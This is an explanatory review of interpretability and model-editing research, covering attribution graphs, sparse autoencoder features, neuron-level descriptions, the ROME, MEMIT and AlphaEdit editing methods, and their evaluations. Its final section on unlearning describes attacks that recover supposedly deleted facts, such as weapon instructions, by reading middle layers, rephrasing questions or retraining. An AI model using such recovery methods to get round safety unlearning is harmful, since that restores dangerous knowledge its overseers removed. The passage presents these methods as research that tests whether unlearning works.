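Fixing the attention patterns and rescaling factors makes a feature's total input equal to the sum of the direct effects on it. For example, a feature that promotes the word "Austin" might receive 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 from a Texas feature, 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 from a feature for naming capitals, and 0.5 from an error term, for a total of 3.0. The graph accounts for all of this input, although nobody can interpret the 0.5 from the error term.

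Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Step 4 typically removes nine tenths of the features and error terms and loses 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. What remains often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use a memorised link between the cities alongside the two-step route.

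The graph describes the substitute network, so the researchers tested this account on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that weren't capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Finally, they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

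This is good evidence that Haiku can use a representation of the state to reach the answer, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce California's capital. It doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes through that route. The researchers suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which would not happen in the model's normal operation, and replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention. Part of the agreement between the graph and the experiment is also guaranteed, because the procedure fixes the activations in the layers before the intervention. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

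*ADAG* (2026) describes attribution graphs automatically and was tested on the same question in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It sorted the features into more than 40 groups. Steering the group labelled "capital city first token" made the model name the state instead of the capital, answering "Texas" with a probability of 93 per cent. Steering the group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" at 53 per cent, with Oklahoma and Atlanta as the main alternatives. Many other groups had labels about other states and their capitals but hardly affected the answer.

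Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for the planned rhyme before the start of the line in about half of the poems. In the other half, it is hard to tell whether Haiku had not planned the rhyme or the transcoder had no feature for the word.

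Other groups have rebuilt the method for small open models. According to Neuronpedia, a platform that hosts interpretability tools, their graphs generally make sense, but some parts are missing or can't be interpreted.

### Reasons to doubt learned features

The features leave out a good deal of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks in the 18-layer model with transcoder features, without error terms, and the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of prompts. To exclude easy cases, they used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Adding the error terms and fixing the attention patterns makes the match exact, but only because the error terms are defined to make up the difference. An error term has no incoming connections, so a researcher who traces an answer back to one has to stop there.

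Even matching outputs would not show that a cross-layer transcoder follows the same steps as the model. It can reproduce a result while skipping the steps that led to it, as it did with the small Boolean model.

Barez and colleagues report that when an autoencoder is retrained with only the random seed changed, often fewer than half of its features stay the same. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to return, while rare ones vary much more. The cause may be the identifiability problem that Méloux and colleagues found in small networks. If many feature directions are similar, several sparse combinations can add up to the same activation, and the training loss does not favour the true one.

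A feature with a sensible label can also have gaps. Barez and colleagues use the term absorption for cases where a general feature stops responding because a more specific one takes over. A feature for words that start with S may not respond to "short" because a separate feature for "short" already includes part of the direction for starting with S. Anyone who used the general feature as a detector would miss those cases. Enlarging the dictionary also changes the features, for example by splitting one for "bank" into "investment bank" and "river bank".

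*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic doubt by pointing out that SAEs, probes and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found activity that seemed to predict social emotions. The results on random networks may be partly due to sparse structure in the text itself, which a random network passes on. Some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but a good average interpretability score isn't enough to show this. The Texas swap is stronger evidence than a label because the answer changed in a specific, predicted way.

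In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Classifiers built on SAE features did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority as a result. This is evidence against using SAEs to detect concepts that researchers can already name and collect examples of. It is weaker evidence against using them to explore a model when nobody knows what to look for, the use that Barez and colleagues recommend.

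### The case for going back to neurons

Neurons avoid some of these problems because they are part of the model itself. There is no second network to train, no reconstruction error and no dictionary that changes with the random seed. The long-standing objection to using neurons is that they are hard to understand and that a circuit would need too many of them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged the second half of that objection in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, first released in November 2025. They found that circuits made of MLP neurons are as sparse as those made of SAE features. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's choice. They also traced questions like the one about Dallas and found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city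 to its state. Steering those neurons changed the answer. Such circuits may not generalise far, since Li and Subramani found that few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the first half, along with much of the evidence for superposition in real networks. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In* and now thinks that paper misread its main example. The paper showed a car feature in InceptionV1 spreading into unrelated dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

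The essay attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's late layers to the network's architecture and to weak tools. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new version. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons would be expected to represent unrelated things with the same neuron, but in smaller versions of the retrained network Cammarata found neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car.

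On this account, most of the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains others that build on it during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron would think its inputs were unrelated.

The evidence for language models is less complete. A neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". Preliminary audits of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 suggest that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

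Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A broad enough description could cover almost any list of passages, so the better test is whether a description predicts how the neuron responds to new text.

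### Goodfire's survey of one model

Goodfire ran that test in November 2026 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

The first step was to switch off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts on every forward pass. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, by 2.9 per cent. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, lowering the typical probability of the right token by about 6 per cent of its value. That is a small effect for so many activations, although an average over ordinary text can hide serious damage to a rarely used skill.

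They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's strong activations and which later neurons used its output, and grouped the activations by these connections. Most neurons had only one group, or one with far larger effects than the others. This addresses the complaint about elastic descriptions, because the groups depend on how the neuron interacts with the rest of the network and not only on whether its passages seem similar to a reader.

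AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers checked the descriptions in three ways.

- Detection: a second model, given only the description, predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: a model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. The predictions recovered 73 per cent of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. If removal raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect result on this test would win back 0.008, the predictions would win back about 0.006.
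- Synthesis: the descriptions were good enough for a model to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test is the most demanding of these because it requires predicting the right activation strength at the right token. Its result covers only strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence. The detection test is easier to pass because it uses random text for comparison. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" would pass even if the neuron responded only to mentions of Colorado's weather.

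### The Jacobian lens and what neurons write

Most descriptions of neurons are based on what makes them fire. Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program in November 2026 also looked at what neurons add to the residual stream, using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

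The lens translates a vector from the middle of a model into words. Suppose a researcher nudges the residual stream slightly at one layer and records how the stream changes at the last layer. The matrix of all such responses is called a Jacobian. Averaging it over many positions and prompts gives a matrix J for that layer, and then

word scores for a vector v = W_U · J · v

where W_U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into logits. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer.

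Because J is an average, it can be wrong about a particular prompt. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that spoil the average. Their version sorts the activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It was better than the original at showing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

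The lens suits neurons well because a neuron always writes the same vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 that fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases.

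Shone and Dunlap tested three common objections to interpreting models through their neurons. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. The objection that facts are spread over many neurons held up better. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

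That last result matters more for editing than the other two. Someone can understand every neuron that helps recall a fact and still have no single place to change it. A survey that labels neurons one at a time also starts from individual neurons, while an editor starts from a behaviour and needs to find every part that contributes to it. As with the *Lion King* neurons, a group of neurons that changes an answer may be one of several that could.

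Shone and Dunlap's *Part 2* (2026) tested neurons as detectors of harmful text, without training them on labelled examples. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than trained classifiers. This resembles Google DeepMind's result for SAE features.

### Whether larger models are easier to read

Goodfire's figure of 92.2 per cent came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model has to keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 per cent.

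| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed on each token still rose steeply. A larger model can therefore leave far more to explain even when the percentage is lower.

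The Goodfire figure has two complications. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, in addition to the experts that the router picks, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If the shared expert is counted, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule, although only 12 per cent are needed if all the neurons are ranked together. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It's unclear whether this applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

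These counts are consistent with the hundred-neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found, because keeping every prediction almost unchanged requires far more of the model than explaining one choice between two verb forms. A hundred neurons may be enough to show how a model chose "are" over "is", but anyone claiming that nothing else in the model affected an answer would have to account for the hundreds of thousands.

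Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), concerns the text that researchers use. It praises Goodfire's work but points out that one of the field's original purposes was to explain and anticipate unexpected harmful behaviour. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts that bring out such behaviour. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can check whether the findings hold for models whose architecture is secret.

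Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks overlap their features when they have too few dimensions. Researchers disagree about how much large networks do the same. The 2026 results make it likely that most strong activations of most neurons have a describable role. They don't establish whether every important concept has its own neurons, and they cover only MLP neurons, which are one part of a transformer.

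### Limits on scaling up

Neither approach yet gives complete coverage. For a 2024 model, attribution graphs gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of prompts. Cammarata's audits of Qwen3 left 2 to 4 per cent of neurons unexplained. The same share of the roughly 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model would be about 27,000 to 53,000. Whether this matters depends on what those neurons do, which the percentage doesn't measure.

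The computation required limits the use of learned features more than the use of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues report that training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computation up front. Circuit Tracer, an open library for attribution graphs, at first supported only two models, with 1 and 2 billion parameters, according to Neuronpedia. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. The J-lens needs only one matrix per layer, and Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Studying neurons requires no extra training, and Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

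Attention is a larger gap. The original attribution graphs show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. In one example, a test model smaller than Haiku completed the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", and the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acted by changing the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. Anthropic later published a way to break down attention, but its researchers have also found significant evidence of superposition in attention, including representations spread across layers. Labelling heads one by one may therefore not be enough. In *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, described MLP blocks as fairly sparse and already tractable but expected attention to need a different tool.

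Analysing long reasoning takes much more work, because each attribution graph explains only one output token. According to a Neuronpedia podcast, an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one prompt. At that rate, a chain of reasoning with 10,000 tokens would take 20,000 hours, or roughly ten working years. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of the reasoning and, instead of relying on a person to read it, trains a classifier to predict from the graph's structure whether the step is correct. This may catch errors, but it doesn't identify the circuit that caused them.

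Rare behaviours are hard for both approaches. An autoencoder reduces its loss mainly by representing common patterns, and its rare features are least likely to reappear when it is retrained with a new seed. In a survey of neurons, an activation that almost never occurs in the sample contributes little to the description or to the average loss. A neuron could therefore pass Goodfire's tests and still have a second role on a kind of prompt that the sample lacked.

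AI agents now do much of the work of labelling. They wrote Goodfire's descriptions, and Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to select neurons for their detectors. Checking the labels is now harder than producing them, because automated tools make systematic mistakes. Cammarata found that one tool reported unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. The automated description of the neuron that adds "John" covers what makes the neuron fire but doesn't mention "John".

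## Experiments that edit a model's weights

Most weight-editing experiments try to change single facts, because researchers can state exactly what the model should answer before and after the edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Researchers using ROME look for the layers that recall a fact and then change one weight matrix there, so the method depends on the idea that finding the parts of a model that produce an answer helps researchers change that answer.

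### Causal tracing

Causal tracing differs from ordinary activation patching mainly in how it makes the corrupted run. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) describes how the researcher keeps the prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of", but adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, "The Colosseum". The noise hides which building the sentence is about, so the probability of "Rome" usually falls sharply. The researcher then restores the clean activation at one token and one layer and measures how much of the lost probability returns. Restoring the output of a single MLP block usually has too small an effect to measure, so researchers restore a window of about ten neighbouring layers. This makes the method imprecise, since ten layers are nearly a third of a typical 32-layer model.

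Meng and colleagues found two places where restoring activations helped. One was in the late layers at the end of the prompt, where any model has to produce its answer. The other was in the MLP blocks of the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. They took the second site to be where the model recalls the fact, and ROME edits an MLP block there.

### The rank-one update

ROME edits W, the matrix that turns an MLP block's neuron outputs into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. It treats W as a store of keys and values. The key k\* for "Colosseum" is the list of neuron outputs at the word's last token, and the value Wk\* carries what the block adds about the Colosseum, such as its location. To make the model say that the Colosseum is in Vienna, ROME changes W so that k\* produces a new value, v\*.

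ROME finds v\* by gradient descent, adjusting the block's output until the model gives "Vienna" a high probability. This step doesn't require knowing how the model represents Vienna, so it is closer to training than to reading a circuit.

The remaining problem is to fit v\* into W while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already stores and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training chose W to minimise the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

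W C = V Kᵀ, where C = K Kᵀ

(The ᵀ swaps rows and columns.) C, the covariance of the keys, records which directions are most common among the stored keys. Researchers estimate it from sample text because they can't list everything a layer stores.

The new matrix W′ should minimise the same error but must satisfy W′k\* = v\*. Adding this condition with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector Λ, gives

W′ C = V Kᵀ + Λ k\*ᵀ

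Subtracting the first equation and multiplying by the inverse of C leaves

W′ = W + Λ k\*ᵀ C⁻¹

The condition W′k\* = v\* then fixes Λ, and the full update is

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which mathematicians call a matrix of rank one. The formula also predicts side effects. For any other key k, the output moves by the same vector, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by

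leak = (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

### A two-dimensional example

Let W and C be the identity matrix, so W initially maps every key to itself. The edit should map the key (1, 0) to the value (0, 1). The value for this key must change by (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The key (0, 1) is perpendicular to the edited key, so its leak is 0 and its output stays at (0, 1). The key (0.6, 0.8) points partly in the same direction as the edited key. Its leak is 0.6, so its output moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). If this key stood for the Pantheon, the edit would also have applied 60% of the change toward Vienna to the Pantheon's output.

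The covariance exists to prevent this. Suppose that the layer stores (0.6, 0.8) nine times, because it is common in text, and the other two keys once each. C is no longer the identity, and the results change:

| Key | Output before | After, with C as the identity | After, with (0.6, 0.8) common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |
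| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |

The output for the common key now barely changes, but the output for the rare key (0, 1), which the simple update did not affect, changes a lot. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leave much more room to avoid such conflicts, but it also stores far more keys.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, inserts thousands in one batch and spreads the change over several layers. It drops the requirement that each new key must produce exactly its new value, and looks instead for the best compromise between old and new associations. If K₁ holds the new keys and R the changes that their outputs need, the update is

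change in W = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

In the example with the identity matrix, this moves the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), because the old and new values count equally. Adjusting a setting that scales C can give the new facts more weight. When editing four layers, MEMIT makes a quarter of the needed change in the first, a third of the remaining change in the second, half of what then remains in the third and the rest in the fourth. It recalculates the keys after each layer because each edit changes the inputs to later layers.

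AlphaEdit (2025) keeps MEMIT's way of finding new values but restricts the update to directions nearly perpendicular to the preserved keys, known as their null space. In the two-dimensional example, fully protecting (0.6, 0.8) would still allow the edit, but the value for (0, 1) would change to (0.75, 0.25). Protecting both keys would make any edit impossible.

### Whether tracing finds the best layer to edit

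Hase and colleagues tested whether ROME's tracing step predicts where its editing step will work, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They traced individual facts, edited the same facts at different layers, and compared the results. The strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work. They then tried several other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and making the model more confident of it. Tracing results helped predict success in one of these variants, but knowing which layer they had edited was a far better predictor.

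One likely reason is that every layer adds to the same residual stream. A block that plays no part in recalling where the Colosseum is can still be edited to add a vector that pushes the answer towards Vienna. A successful edit at one location is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact there. Interventions on randomly chosen attention heads raise the same doubt.

Park and Jo repeated the comparison in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. They moved a four-layer editing window through each model and compared its success with the tracing scores, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree perfectly. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because editing Dream kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. Faulty tracing doesn't seem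 to explain the low correlation, since two other ways of locating the fact, one based on gradients and one on switching off MLP blocks, each agreed with tracing at 0.98 in Dream.

Tracing was a better guide to which token to edit than to which layer. In both models, edits worked best at the last token of the subject and much less well at later tokens, as tracing suggested. Park and Jo chose the layers by trying them, which is safer than relying on tracing, because tracing agreed almost perfectly with the editing results in one model and little in the other.

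### Results under realistic tests

Early papers reported success rates close to 100 per cent, but their tests were lenient. Many used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer before it predicts each next one. If the new answer is "Inter Miami", the model gets credit for producing "Miami" after being given "Inter". Wanli Yang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called QAEdit from ordinary question-answering datasets and let the models write their own answers. Success after a single edit averaged 38.5 per cent, compared with 96.8 per cent reported in earlier work.

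Results are much worse after many edits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, made 1,000 edits one after another in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They let the edited model answer freely and used another language model to judge the answers. These are the percentages of edited facts it got right on three datasets:

| Method | ZsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
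| No edit | 4.4 | 1.0 | 9.8 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EtCon, the new method | 69.4 | 59.6 | 75.1 |

After editing with MEMIT, the model did worse than the unedited model. It also got almost no unrelated questions right, so the edits had failed to insert the facts and had also broken the model. AlphaEdit did better on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, scoring 61.0 per cent on CounterFact but less than 19 per cent on the other two datasets.

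Facts that follow from an edit, such as the birthplace of a company's new chief executive, are even harder to get right. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) tested multi-step questions about such facts on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 after a long sequence of edits. With AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer 91.2 per cent of the time under teacher forcing and 60.4 per cent when it wrote freely, but it answered only 7.9 per cent of the multi-step questions correctly.

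Edits to the diffusion models succeeded less often when the new answer was longer. CounterFact, a standard dataset, contains few longer answers, since about 98 per cent of its new answers are a single token under LLaDA's tokeniser. When Park and Jo used four-token answers instead of single-token ones, success fell from 92 to 27 per cent in LLaDA but only from 98 to 89 per cent in a comparable ordinary model. MEMIT had calculated the new value for a blank answer, but a diffusion model also works from partly filled answers as it writes. Including partly filled answers in the calculation raised LLaDA's success rate to 73 per cent.

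Rewording a prompt can also undo an edit, especially one that changes several facts about the same subject. These facts share nearly the same key, so a single new value must work for all of them. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) measured how much random noise such a value could tolerate before the model lost the new answer. The average tolerance was 92.9 for a single fact and 23.3 for several facts about one subject. Turning the original statement into a question or an instruction shifted the edited output by an average of 26.1, more than the shared value could tolerate on average.

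The keys hardly changed with the wording, but the inverse covariance in the update formula magnified the small differences, much as it moved the rare key in the table above. When Liu and colleagues replaced the covariance matrix C with the identity matrix, the shift fell to 17.4. They argue that this is safe because the keys of different subjects are almost perpendicular, with a similarity of about 0.04 in one comparison. That seems reasonable for a single edit, but if 1,000 edits of equal size each leaked 4 per cent in random directions, the total disturbance would be about 0.04 × √1,000, or 1.3 times the size of one edit.

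### Damage that the usual tests miss

In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) looked for damage to unedited facts. Many deployed models answer using retrieved documents, which can contradict the facts stored in the models' weights. Anand tested whether 1,000 sequential edits change whether a model's answers follow the document in such cases.

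The main model was again Qwen2.5-7B. Anand edited facts from CounterFact and then asked about 174 others with different subjects, all of which the unedited model knew confidently. Each question came with a passage that agreed with the model's memory, reported a genuine update, made a false claim, or made the claim with an unsupported appeal to authority. The measure was

preference = log P(the alternative answer) − log P(the remembered answer)

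A model with good judgement should have strong preferences in some cases and weak ones in others, and be right more often when its preference is strong. Anand therefore recorded how widely the preferences spread. Anand also ranked the decisions by strength of preference and averaged the error rate over every possible cut-off, from answering only the surest cases to answering all of them. This average indicates how well a system could avoid mistakes by declining to answer when the model is unsure.

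Anand compared MEMIT and AlphaEdit with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a small low-rank change to the weights. Anand measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, where guessing scores 25 per cent. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| After 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of preferences, relative to before | Rise in average error rate (points) |
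|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.75% | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Random change of matched size | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.64 | 10.7 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.62 | 10.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.70 | 0.53 | 16.4 |

The cautious LoRA did not change the exam score, but it made the model much worse at judging documents. Among the quarter of decisions with the strongest preferences, the error rate rose from 21.7 to 34.2 per cent. LoRA made the model rely too much on its memory, while MEMIT made it accept the passage slightly too often. The two methods did about equal harm because both made the model worse at distinguishing cases where it should use the passage from those where it should use its memory.

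The study's controls make it persuasive. Running the procedure with no edit reproduced the original results, and a random change as large as the edit had almost no effect. Anand also added noise at five strengths to test whether any sufficiently damaged model would show the same effects. Noise that cut the exam score to 37.25 per cent raised the average error rate by 8.8 points. MEMIT raised the error rate by more, even though the exam score was higher, at 60.50 per cent.

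MEMIT is the stronger case here. The cautious LoRA tripled the model's perplexity, and noise that raised perplexity almost as much did about four fifths as much harm, although it also ruined the exam score. In another control, Anand repeated the edits with the new answers shuffled among the facts. At 100 edits, this reproduced the whole effect of a more aggressive LoRA, so Anand treated that result as a by-product of fine-tuning and removed it from the main findings. At 1,000 edits, the shuffled version destroyed the model, so the control couldn't show whether the effect there was also a by-product of fine-tuning.

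The effect also appeared with a second dataset, with reworded questions and in another model, Mistral-7B. In Mistral-7B, the size of the effect varied more than threefold depending only on the order of the same 1,000 edits.

MEMIT had changed five layers, and Anand could add or remove each layer's change separately. Any one change alone had practically no effect on the spread of preferences, and removing any one from the full edit recovered only about half of the loss. Someone checking the layers one at a time would have found nothing wrong. Single-part ablations in circuit research have the same weakness.

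In a full retrieval test, the search for each question returned a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2 per cent in the unedited model to 47.1 per cent with the cautious LoRA, 45.4 per cent with MEMIT and 2.9 per cent with AlphaEdit. Real searches would rarely return such a misleading mix, so the drops would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

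Anand ran five pairings of model and method with aggressive or published settings, and three fell to chance on the exam: AlphaEdit on Qwen, and both MEMIT and the aggressive LoRA on Mistral. In all three, edit success stayed at 1.00 and the locality scores looked normal. The usual tests compare the probabilities of two given answers, so a model that can no longer write a sensible sentence may still give "Vienna" a higher probability than "Rome".

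Li and colleagues also applied 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact to Qwen2.5-7B, and the success rate was 0.0 per cent when the model wrote freely. Results also depend on the details of the procedure. MEMIT did not collapse on Qwen when Anand applied it in ten batches of 100, but it failed when Li and colleagues made the edits one at a time. Anand also estimated the key covariance from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have contributed to some of the collapses.

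### Newer editing methods

EtCon edits a model in two stages. The first trains only selected MLP layers on the new fact, and stops raising the new answer's probability once it has increased enough. In the second, the model writes complete answers, and reinforcement learning rewards those that are accurate and consistent. Adding this second stage to AlphaEdit in Llama 3 raised success on ZsRE from 18.7 to 50.4 per cent, while applying it to an unedited model raised success only from 2.8 to 5.2 per cent. An initial edit therefore seems necessary, perhaps because reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the model almost never gives.

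The second stage didn't repair the damage to other facts. AlphaEdit had reduced accuracy on unrelated questions from 38.6 to 6.3 per cent, and after the second stage it was 5.4 per cent. EtCon's own first stage does much less damage, and in Qwen the complete method lowered this accuracy only from 28.5 to 24.4 per cent.

Jung and colleagues' method, GLIME, trains on each new fact together with a few earlier edits and examples of good general answers. It also removes from each update any component that overlaps with the directions of earlier updates. In the Llama 3.1 test, GLIME's success rate was 83.0 per cent in free writing, compared with 60.4 for AlphaEdit, and 18.4 per cent on multi-step questions, compared with 7.9. The model still failed to update most of the facts implied by an edit.

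In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that editing methods make models lose old knowledge partly because they alter the same layers for every fact. In their test, existing methods began to decline significantly after about 5,000 of 20,000 edits. They trained one network to pick the layers for each fact and another to calculate the changes, with rewards based on how well the edits worked. Their method improved on RLEdit, a strong earlier method, by an average of 8.48 per cent while changing half as many layers. Choosing the location does seem to help when the choice is learned from the results of edits rather than based on tracing.

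These methods work better largely because they train the model on the behaviour the editor wants, which makes them similar to ordinary fine-tuning. Anand's study included none of them, so their effect on how models judge documents is unknown.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a model, such as private details or instructions for building a weapon. It is a harder test than replacing a fact, because an edit can stop the model from giving an answer without removing the underlying information.

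Vaidehi Patil and colleagues (2023) used ROME and similar methods to delete facts from GPT-J and then tried to recover them. Some of their attacks read traces of the answer from the model's middle layers, and others rephrased the question. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer was among a limited number of guesses, and the attacks succeeded 38 per cent of the time.

Retraining is the more demanding check of whether unlearning has removed information. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) retrained models that had undergone various kinds of unlearning, using some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove. They then tested the models on other such facts that nobody could work out from the first set. For information from the models' original training, this recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. The retraining had not taught them those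 answers, so the weights must still have contained them. The unlearning methods were general and did not target a known circuit.

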